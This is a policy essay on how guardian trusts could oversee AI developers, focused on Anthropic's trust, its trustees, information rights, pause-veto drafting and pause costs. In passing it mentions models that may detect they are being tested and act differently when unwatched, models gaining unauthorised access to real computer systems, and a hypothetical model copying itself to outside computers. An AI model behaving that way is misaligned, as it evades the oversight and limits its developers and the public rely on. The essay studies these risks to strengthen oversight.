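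A nomination committee can include outsiders, as at Reuters, where representatives of press associations help to pick candidates. Outsiders may know good people whom the trustees have never met. But the company can influence the committee through its own seats or through the other members' employers. If two university deans sat on an AI developer's committee, for example, the developer could offer their universities research grants and discounted computing power.

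Governments have the best claim to represent the public that a dangerous model would harm, and their appointees might be allowed to see classified evidence. But appointees tend to serve whoever appointed them. Siena's local governments chose most of the council of the foundation that lost control of the bank Monte dei Paschi, and the president can dismiss the officials who supervise U.S. Steel's golden share. A government may also be a customer whose armed forces want the model that the trustees are considering stopping. It would be safer to let a court or regulator reject candidates for listed conflicts of interest, but not propose candidates of its own.

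Employees often know about a problem first, which is the best reason to give them a say over one trustee, as Guardian journalists have at the Scott Trust. But most employees at an AI developer own shares, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the directors in 2023. A staff trustee would also depend on managers for her job. If founders want a staff trustee, only safety staff should vote, by secret ballot, and the company should have to pay her salary for several years if it dismisses her.

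A reasonable compromise is for an outside committee to propose three candidates for each vacancy and for the serving trustees to choose one. If they have not chosen within ninety days, the committee's first choice would take the seat. The trustees might occasionally get a colleague they did not want, but a company could no longer benefit from seats staying empty.

### Anthropic's trustees since 2023

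According to Anthropic, its board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Serving trustees have elected the later ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Somebody had to choose them, and the founders' influence should fade as those trustees leave, with only one of the original five remaining.

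The company still has a say in appointments. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must consult the chief executive and the directors about new trustees and consider their views. This might reveal a serious problem with a candidate, but it also requires the trustees to seek Dario Amodei's opinion of their future colleagues when they may one day need to overrule him.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports the latest changes. Nine people have served so far, besides a Delaware trust institution that handles narrow administrative matters:

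| Trustee | Served | Position when appointed | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | September 2023 to now | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | |
| Jason Matheny | September to December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | September 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Joined the US AI Safety Institute |
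| Kanika Bahl | September 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Term ended |
| Zach Robinson | September 2023 to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | Term ended |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to now | Head of the Center for a New American Security | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment, former California Supreme Court judge | Became an Anthropic executive |
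| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to now | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | |
| Chris Stubbs | October 2026 to now | Harvard astrophysicist, former dean of science | |

By these dates, the trust has not had five members since December 2023. It had three when Anthropic announced each of the four directors the trust has appointed so far. If the trustees chose directors by majority vote, two people could have decided all four appointments.

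### From charity leaders to public officials

Only one of the trust's first five trustees, Christiano, was a technical AI safety researcher. Matheny worked on technology and security policy, and the other three ran charities. One of them, Robinson, later led the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded a lot of AI safety research.

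The trust has still changed a good deal. The four newer trustees came from national security, law, central banking and academic science. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four people now serving has made a career in it. Cuéllar came closest among the newer trustees, having co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models (Anthropic, 2026).

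There is a good case for the newer trustees. When Anthropic created the trust, it expected the trustees to stay out of daily decisions and concentrate on extreme events and other long-range issues. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when it had to make enormous decisions within days, on poor information and under heavy political pressure. Trustees deciding whether to pause AI development would face much the same conditions. Stubbs was on one of the teams that discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, a result few physicists had expected. He has had to decide whether a surprising measurement is real, as a trustee would with an alarming test result.

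But some of the questions would be very specialised. Suppose a model refuses to help with a biological weapon in every test, and a few researchers suspect it could tell it was being tested. A good general scientist would ask how the company had ruled this out. She might not know whether to believe the answer, because that depends on how much the model's written reasoning reveals and how well researchers can detect what it leaves out.

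The trust's directors do not fill this gap. According to Anthropic, Vas Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and that experience is very relevant to deciding whether a product is safe enough. But in October, Dario Amodei was the only AI researcher on the board. The trustees and their directors would therefore get much of their technical advice from Amodei, whom they might have to overrule, or from his staff. Christiano, who could have challenged that advice, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

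A guardian body probably needs two safety researchers, alongside people who have run large institutions and can resist a determined chief executive. It does not need five researchers, who might all share the same assumptions and have friends at the company.

### Terms, pay and conflicts of interest

Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees regularly re-evaluate them. These short terms make it as easy to drop an awkward trustee as a lazy one. A trustee who argued for an unpopular pause in March could need the other trustees' votes by September.

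Short service also leaves trustees little time to learn. The five who have left served for about fifteen months on average, and three of them left within about seven months. A non-renewable five-year term, with one of the five seats opening each year, would give trustees time to understand the company and no reason to seek anyone's approval for a second term. The guardian would sometimes have a poor member for years, so it would need a way to remove one for serious neglect.

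Anthropic says its trustees hold no shares in the company, take none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Its announcements don't give the amount of pay or the number of meetings, which would help outsiders judge how closely the trustees can follow the company's work. A body that met only twice a year, the minimum for the Reuters trustees, could miss an entire ninety-day training run. Pay should be enough for a busy person to set aside a day or two a week, and the company should not be able to change it during a trustee's term.

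A ban on owning shares doesn't prevent other conflicts of interest. In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust after seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee, but outsiders can't check, and the remaining trustees now know that such jobs are possible. Matheny applied a much stricter standard in 2023, when he left to avoid a potential conflict. A charter could bar trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave, though some good candidates would refuse to serve on those terms.

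Grants could create a similar problem. Kahn reports that Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations, among other uses. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth $75 billion. Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofits that depend on outside money. Neither is known to have been offered money from the fund, but a trustee could hesitate to stop a model if a pause would reduce the value of a fund that might support their organisation. The simplest rule would bar the fund from giving to any organisation that employs a trustee.

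Trustees who help with a company's projects may also find it harder to be skeptical of its managers' claims. Anthropic, for example, expects Bernanke to contribute to its economic research, though this is probably good for the research. Now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares, trustees may also own some indirectly through pension and index funds. A small indirect holding hardly matters, as long as the trustees disclose it.

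### Why outside directors know too little

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, presents a mathematical model of a chief executive deciding how much to tell the directors of an ordinary company. If he tells them more, they give better advice, but they also learn enough to interfere with his plans. He may therefore tell a strict, independent board less than a friendly one. Anthropic's trustees are exposed to this problem because they advise the managers and also elect directors who can dismiss those managers.

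In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas tested how the effect of outside directors depends on their access to information. New American rules in the early 2000s had forced many companies to add outside directors. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, such as those followed by many financial analysts, and worsened at companies where information was hard to get. The study measured profits and share prices rather than safety. But an unreleased AI model is about as hard to learn about as anything a company owns, so adding independent people without giving them information could easily make decisions worse.

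Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information and resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but trustees might want to read customers' conversations to see how people misuse a model. An outside arbitrator with the right security clearances should settle such disputes within days.

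A right to request information is also of little use to trustees who do not know that the information exists. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The notice rights that loops described do not seem to cover such incidents. Anthropic may well have told the trustees promptly, but they should not have to rely on its goodwill.

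### What a trustee needs before a pause

The company should therefore have to send the guardian some information automatically. It should notify the guardian before a large training run starts, send test results at fixed points during the run, perhaps after each quarter of the planned computing, and report any serious incident or failed test within 24 hours. With the results, it should send the raw data, a list of the tests it decided not to run, and any written disagreement among its researchers, because a two-page summary from a manager who wants to release the model would leave out much of what matters.

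Trustees should also meet the head of safety every month with no other manager present, and be free to call any researcher. Outside evaluators should send their findings to the guardian and the company at the same time. Anthropic plans to have METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, independently review its July incidents. If METR also reported to the trustees, they could compare its account with the managers'.

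Part-time trustees can't read all this material themselves. A $200 million endowment could provide $10 million a year, which might pay for five technical staff at $800,000 each and leave $6 million for outside tests, lawyers and the trustees' fees. The salaries are high for a charity because a guardian has to compete with AI developers for the same people.

The guardian should have lawyers who work only for it. Morley and his co-authors designed Anthropic's trust while acting as the company's lawyers, and two of them are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which also advised Anthropic on its flotation. The firm could hardly advise the trustees in a dispute with its own client, though there is nothing improper in its having done this work. The Reuters trustees had separate lawyers when Thomson Reuters sold its financial data business.

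Trustees must also be able to act without risking their savings. Delaware allows a trust deed to protect trustees from paying damages for anything short of wilful misconduct. The deed should include this protection, and the company should buy several years of insurance in advance so that it cannot cancel the cover during a dispute. This protection would also shelter trustees who did nothing, which is another reason to give an outside enforcer the right to go to court.

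Companies can publish such terms without obvious harm. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has published its trust agreement online. The agreement has sections on how trustees are appointed and removed, when they need the consent of the trust's creator, and who is liable when they act with that consent.

### A protected channel for employees

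Even a well-staffed guardian will miss problems that engineers notice. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to let certain safety employees report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company. Directors and officers must see the reports at least once a quarter, but the law gives trustees no right to see them. A ninety-day training run could also finish between one quarterly report and the next.

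The law also protects these employees from retaliation for reporting to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. A trustee does not clearly belong to any of these groups. A developer could fix this by promising in every employment and severance contract that staff may speak to the guardian about safety. An outside lawyer should receive the reports and remove the names. A report should lead to an inquiry within days but never to an automatic pause, because someone could use an anonymous report to sabotage a rival's project.

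*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic used concealed clauses in severance contracts to stop departing employees from criticising it, and backed off only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder said in 2024 that the company would not enforce such clauses against people who raised safety concerns. Former employees may still keep quiet if they do not know about that promise or do not trust it.

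### A checklist

Each requirement below has a sign of failure that someone could observe before an emergency. The last column applies the list to Anthropic's trust as of early December 2026.

| Requirement | Sign of failure | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not influence who joins | Executives comment privately on candidates | Fails: trustees must consult the chief executive |
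| Every seat is filled | A seat stays empty for more than ninety days | Fails: never at full strength since December 2023 |
| Trustees stay long enough to learn | Most leave within two years | Fails: three of the five who left did so within about seven months |
| Some can challenge a safety test | Nobody has worked in AI safety research | Fails since Christiano left in April 2024 |
| Trustees do not hope for jobs or grants | One joins the company soon after leaving | Fails: Cuéllar became an executive |
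| Warnings arrive automatically | Trustees learn of an incident from the news | Unclear: the known notice rights do not cover failed tests |
| The guardian has its own staff, lawyers and budget | Its only advisers work for the company | Unclear: none announced |
| Honest mistakes do not ruin trustees | A candidate declines because of legal risk | Unclear: no public case |
| Employees can reach the guardian safely | Staff go to the press first | Unclear: no channel announced |

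"Unclear" may be too harsh in places, because some arrangements could exist in private. "Fails" is a judgment about the design and its record, not about the people who serve.

The trustees could correct several of these weaknesses without changing the charter. They could elect a fifth member who has worked in AI safety, publish their fees and the number of their meetings, and agree not to take jobs at Anthropic for two years after leaving. They could also exercise their right to request resources by asking for technical staff and their own lawyer. If the company refused, they would at least learn how limited that right is before they needed it in an emergency.

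## Drafting a pause veto and using it for the first time

Well-informed trustees still need a clause that sets out what they may stop, on what grounds and for how long. A badly drafted veto makes the first use so risky that a sensible trustee keeps putting it off.

### Consent or a power to stop

A consent requirement keeps the model on hold until the guardian body agrees, while a power to stop, like the one in Belgium's golden shares, lets the company carry on until the guardian objects.

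Requiring consent also makes managers bring evidence to the guardian. And a guardian that answers requests all year can refuse one without causing a crisis. But trustees who approve thirty requests a year may start approving everything by habit, and they will share the blame for any model they approve. A power to stop leaves managers alone most of the time, which investors will prefer, but a trustee has to start the dispute herself. A sensible mixture would require consent before the largest training runs, before a new model does research unsupervised inside the company, and before release. The guardian could also have a power to stop for anything that goes wrong in between.

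Anthropic's trust already has a kind of consent right, though it comes from company policy rather than the charter. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy normally approve it, but the board and the trust must also approve it if the case for carrying on depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway.

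This right has large gaps. The policy does not specify who decides how heavily the case depends on rivals, so presumably the executives who sign the report do. The report mostly covers models that customers are already using, and the policy does not specify what happens to those models if the trust refuses. The board can also rewrite the policy after consulting the trustees, without needing their consent. A drafter could fix all this by putting the right in the charter, attaching it to each decision to train or release, and keeping the model off until the trust agrees.

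### What the veto covers and what sets it off

Release is the easiest stage to control, because it happens on a known day and the company has not yet promised the model to anyone. But a veto over release doesn't protect against thieves copying a model, or against a model misbehaving during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. Internal use is harder to define, since engineers try out half-finished models all day. Anthropic's reporting rules offer a usable threshold, because they single out internal models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A charter could require consent at that point but not for ordinary testing.

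A veto over training can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but the trustees would have to act on forecasts, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it has finished training. Stopping a run destroys little work, because developers save copies of the model at intervals and can resume from the last one. They lose mainly time and the use of some computers.

The trigger could be a fixed test or the trustees' judgment. With a fixed test, the trustees avoid an argument because everyone, including a judge, can see whether the model failed. But tests quickly become outdated. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with broader standards, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 over the change, according to *The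 Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could make Anthropic stop. Anthropic and SaferAI both had a point. Anthropic has since made two revisions within four months to its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Relying on the trustees' judgment lets them respond to surprises, but they then take all the blame. A veto can combine judgment with named tests if failing a test automatically triggers a short delay, which the trustees can extend only by giving written reasons. The guardian should be able to replace an outdated test after hearing the company's objections.

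A veto should not depend on what rivals are doing. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, where necessary, if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have shown that they can contain the risks. This promise does not cover the most likely case, in which some rivals are careful and others are not. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. Trustees would know even less about rivals' secret models, so a veto that depended on rivals' conduct might never be used.

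The company also has to be willing to obey the trigger. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected anger over the company's move away from "hard commitments" in February 2026, and pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had always kept the right to revise them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. Similarly, if a veto's trigger caught every leading model, the guardian would end up waiving it every time, and people would stop taking the test seriously.

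### How long it lasts, who can lift it and who hears about it

An open-ended pause gives managers a strong reason to fix the problem, but it frightens investors, and a guardian who orders one by mistake can lose the company a lot of money. A fixed pause ends automatically, but managers may wait it out. The charter could let two of five trustees order a seven-day pause, a majority order a thirty-day pause, and four renew a pause on the basis of new written findings. Trustees could then act quickly on weak evidence without being able to stop the company for long.

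Somebody has to be able to lift a pause, because trustees can be wrong or bribed. How hard it is for shareholders to override a pause depends on who holds the votes as well as on the majority required. Anthropic's founders have 50.1 percent of the general vote, so if they backed an override, they would need only a third of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds and about half to reach 75 percent. Excluding founders' and employees' votes would help, but the remaining outside investors would have the clearest financial reason to end a pause. A panel of outside experts seems safer, provided it decides only whether a reasonable trustee could have found the risk serious. Its decision should take effect no earlier than day 14, or managers will appeal immediately and treat the pause as optional.

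Publishing each use of the veto lets outsiders judge the guardian and makes it harder for the guardian to quietly trade a veto for concessions. British ministers made such a trade with BP, though they did it openly. Publishing could also reveal a security flaw, move the share price and make trustees more reluctant to act. The charter could require the guardian to publish the fact of a pause at once and the reasons within two weeks, without details that would help an attacker. The guardian could report very short delays only as a yearly count, and outsiders would still learn more from that than they know about the two delays at OpenAI.

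### When a first use is worth the risk

The first use of a veto is likely to be much riskier for its holder than later uses. No court has yet interpreted the clause, and the engineers have never received an order to pause. Managers who lose the dispute may spend the next year getting the rules changed. The trustees also have no record of being right, so a single false alarm could discredit them. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their own seats within days.

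A trustee should therefore count the possible loss of the veto as part of the price of using it. A simple rule is to use it when

H × (1 − r) > C + q × V

Here H is the expected harm that the pause would avoid if no other developer existed, r is the fraction of that harm that rivals would cause anyway, and C is the cost of the pause. Using the veto destroys it with probability q, and V is the value of the harm the veto could prevent in later years if it survived.

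The following numbers are invented. Trustees at Tarn, the imaginary AI developer, see a 2 percent chance that a new model will cause a $1 trillion disaster, and think a thirty-day pause would let engineers remove half of that risk. H, the expected harm removed, is then $10 billion. Rivals would cause 40 percent of that harm anyway, so the pause would prevent $6 billion. The pause itself costs $2 billion. The trustees also value their future power at $20 billion and see a 30 percent chance of losing it if they use the veto, which adds $6 billion to the cost. The total cost of $8 billion exceeds the $6 billion of harm prevented, so they should not use the veto.

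Suppose the trustees had already ordered six delays of three days each, for missing test results and similar faults. Engineers know the procedure, investors have seen the company survive it, and the chance of losing the power in a serious dispute has fallen to 5 percent. The expected cost of a serious pause drops to $3 billion, so the same pause is now worth ordering. If each short delay cost $100 million and carried a 1 percent chance of losing the power, equivalent to another $200 million, the six together cost $1.8 billion. The trustees would still come out $1.2 billion ahead after one serious pause, even if the short delays prevented no harm.

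The last term of the rule can mislead a cautious trustee. V is high only if the trustees would use the veto later, or if managers believe they would. If the trustees decide every time that using the veto is too risky, the veto they are protecting is worth little. A trustee who is told to save it for a bigger emergency should ask why managers would be more likely to obey then, with more money at stake.

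Trustees should also be suspicious of estimates of r, because managers will want to set it close to 1. It could exceed 1 if the pause let a reckless competitor take the lead, which is Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone. If rivals copied the pause, r could fall below zero, because the pause would then prevent some of their harm too.

Money is a poor measure of a disaster that might kill millions of people, but the rule works in any unit. In the worst cases, both H and V are so large that C hardly matters. The trustees must then decide whether the present danger is greater than the later dangers that a surviving veto might stop.

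### What silence reveals

An unused veto may be working as intended, because managers who expect a refusal test a model for longer before they ask for approval. It may also be ineffective. Outsiders cannot tell which until something happens that should make the guardian act.

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief after new evidence, shows how quickly confidence should fall. Suppose an observer is 80 percent sure that the trustees would use their veto. The company then releases a model that has failed an important test, and the trustees do nothing in public. The observer thinks willing trustees would have visibly stepped in half the time, since they might have had good reasons to let the model go or might have acted privately. Unwilling trustees would never have stepped in. The observer's new belief should be

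(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.67

A second missed occasion lowers it to 50 percent, a third to 33 percent and a fourth to 20 percent. By then managers would probably plan as if the veto did not exist.

An observer's belief that the trustees are willing to use the veto should barely change during years in which nothing goes wrong. It also falls more slowly if the trustees often act in private. If willing trustees would act publicly only one time in ten, an occasion that passes without public action lowers the belief from 80 percent to 78 percent. But managers know what the trustees did in private, so timid trustees can lose influence inside the company while outsiders still believe in them.

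### Why a mild veto can win more

In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of how a veto can work without being used. In the model, one side makes a proposal, and the other either accepts it or gets a fixed alternative.

Suppose a developer wants to test a new model for two weeks before release, while its guardian would prefer eight. If the guardian uses its veto, the model stays off the market for twelve weeks. The guardian dislikes four weeks as much as twelve, since both are four weeks away from what it wants, so four is the shortest test it will accept. The developer therefore proposes four weeks, twice what it wanted, and the guardian agrees without using its veto.

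A harsher veto would achieve less. If it kept the model off the market for twenty weeks, the guardian would rather accept the two weeks of testing the developer wants than use it. With a veto of only nine weeks, the guardian could hold out for seven weeks of testing. This is a good reason to let a guardian impose short delays as well as a full stop.

Both sides in this model know exactly what the other will accept, so nobody has to use a veto. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of American presidents, drops that assumption. A president may reject an acceptable bill to look tough and get a better one next time, and Cameron found that Congress often made concessions after a veto. A guardian could similarly gain from refusing a borderline AI model early on. But Congress cannot easily dismiss a president over a veto, and a guardian that blocked a safe model to protect its reputation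 could hardly publish its real reasons.

### Powers that lapsed, and one that came back

In April 1792, three years into the American presidency, Thomas Jefferson warned George Washington of a growing belief that "no President will ever venture to use" the veto. Washington used it the next day, on a bill that divided House seats among the states. Congress failed to override him and passed a different bill.

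British monarchs let their veto lapse, although Parliament never abolished it. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, but the last monarch to refuse it was Queen Anne in March 1708, when ministers feared that a bill to arm a Scottish militia would help a French invasion. In 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. George V considered refusing assent to Irish home rule before the First World War but gave it in the end. Disuse was probably as much a result of the monarch's declining power as a cause of it, because ministers who answered to Parliament had taken over most of the monarch's role.

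Frequent use does not guarantee that a veto survives, either. Canada's federal government used its power of disallowance to strike down 112 provincial laws between 1867 and 1943. The power is still in the constitution, but the provinces came to see it as illegitimate and no government has used it since. Routine delays would not keep a guardian's veto usable if staff and investors thought the guardian had no right to interfere.

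A veto can sometimes work even after decades without use. Under the Scotland Act 1998, a British minister may block a Scottish bill that would damage the working of laws on matters reserved to the UK Parliament. The minister has four weeks to act and must give reasons. No minister used the power until January 2023, when Alister Jack blocked a bill that would have made it easier to change one's legal gender. The Scottish government sued, lost and did not appeal. Jack had a powerful government behind him, but it must also have helped that the grounds, deadline and duty to give reasons had been in the statute for over twenty years.

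### What a pause would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 made it possible to estimate C roughly. The company has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion, or about $194 million a day, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic may have to pay for some of the capacity even if it goes unused. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a lower total of $417 billion, apparently because it counts only leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside the main total.

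Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $184 million a day, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These figures allow rough estimates for different kinds of thirty-day pause. The assumptions in the middle column are invented:

| What stops for thirty days | Assumption | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | It uses a fifth of the computing capacity, which then sits idle | $1.2 billion |
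| One release | The new model would have raised revenue by 20 percent | $1.1 billion |
| All sales | Customers pay nothing | $5.5 billion |

The first two estimates are probably too high, because Anthropic could use the idle computers for other work and many customers would buy the new model a month later. None of the estimates includes customers who leave permanently.

Anthropic could afford any of these, and a month's pause would not bankrupt it. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the flotation and the private share sale alongside it, according to Zinner, and Mowshowitz found that it already had $131 billion on hand. Together, these sums are more than three times the computing bill for the first year.

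A pause of a year or more would be different. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to arise before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, while its annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. It therefore has to keep growing to pay its bills. Dario Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so it has some room for bad luck. The trustees could ask whether those plans would also survive a six-month pause.

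Flexible contracts would make a pause cheaper. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could end the contract for about $3.75 billion. But flexible contracts can be expensive when there is no pause. Rijo blames $5 billion of short-term computing for turning a second-quarter profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

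The loss to shareholders could be much larger than any of these sums. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The next day they closed at $88.91, a fall of about 8 percent, or $110 billion, even though there had been no pause. The trustees should not count all of such a fall in C, since much of what Anthropic's shareholders lost in a pause might go to its rivals' shareholders. But angry investors would make the trustees more likely to lose their power, so the fall would still raise q.

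Something close to a trial of a pause veto took place in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, after the restrictions ended. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that similar action could happen again and seriously harm its reputation.

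Anthropic does not seem to have said how much those nineteen days cost. Before the shutdown, it reportedly expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. It made $974 million, and Mowshowitz's growth figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion, so the quarter went better than planned even though both models were off for most of its last three weeks. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz mainly blames weaker models and competition from OpenAI.

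The shutdown probably did little harm because few customers depended on either model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and only about two hundred organisations had access to Mythos. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had built into their software would do far more harm, which is a strong argument for acting before release. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also points out that a planned pause would apply to the next model, under a rule the company had accepted in advance. Anthropic obeyed the government within hours because the order had the force of law, and trustees could not count on the same speed.

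### A first use, step by step

The guardian should rehearse using the veto. Once a year it could order the company to stop a training run for an hour, which would show whether the engineers know whom to obey and whether the run restarts properly. It also shouldn't save its first real use for the worst emergency. Suppose Tarn's charter contains the graduated powers described above, and alarming test results arrive on day 40 of a 90-day run.

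That day, the chair privately warns the chief executive in writing, naming the test, explaining the fear and listing the evidence that would remove it. Many disputes should end at this stage, as the Granite City dispute did after the government made its threat.

On day 41 the guardian requests any evidence the company has not already sent and a repeat of the test by an outside laboratory, both by day 43. It should ask a specific question, such as whether the model behaves differently when it seems to believe that nobody is watching, because a demand to prove that the model is safe would produce a long report that doesn't answer the question.

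If the reply is late or unconvincing, the guardian orders a seven-day delay. It only has to claim that it cannot yet tell whether the model is dangerous. Tarn saves a copy of the half-trained model and gives the computers other work. If Tarn had Anthropic's computing bills and the run used a fifth of Tarn's computing capacity, a week's delay would waste at most about $270 million. The guardian's lawyers use the week to prepare for court.

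On day 50, if a majority of the trustees find the risk serious, they order a full pause of thirty days. The order lists the conditions for restarting, and training resumes as soon as the company meets them, so the guardian cannot keep adding new ones. If the danger is immediate, for example because the model has started copying itself to outside computers, the guardian should skip the earlier steps and order the full pause at once.

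The guardian announces the pause the same day and publishes its reasons by day 64. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they gave no examples to support their stated reason, which made them harder to defend. After the restart, the guardian should publish what the engineers found. If the alarm was false, it should say so and report what the pause cost, because the managers will disclose both anyway.
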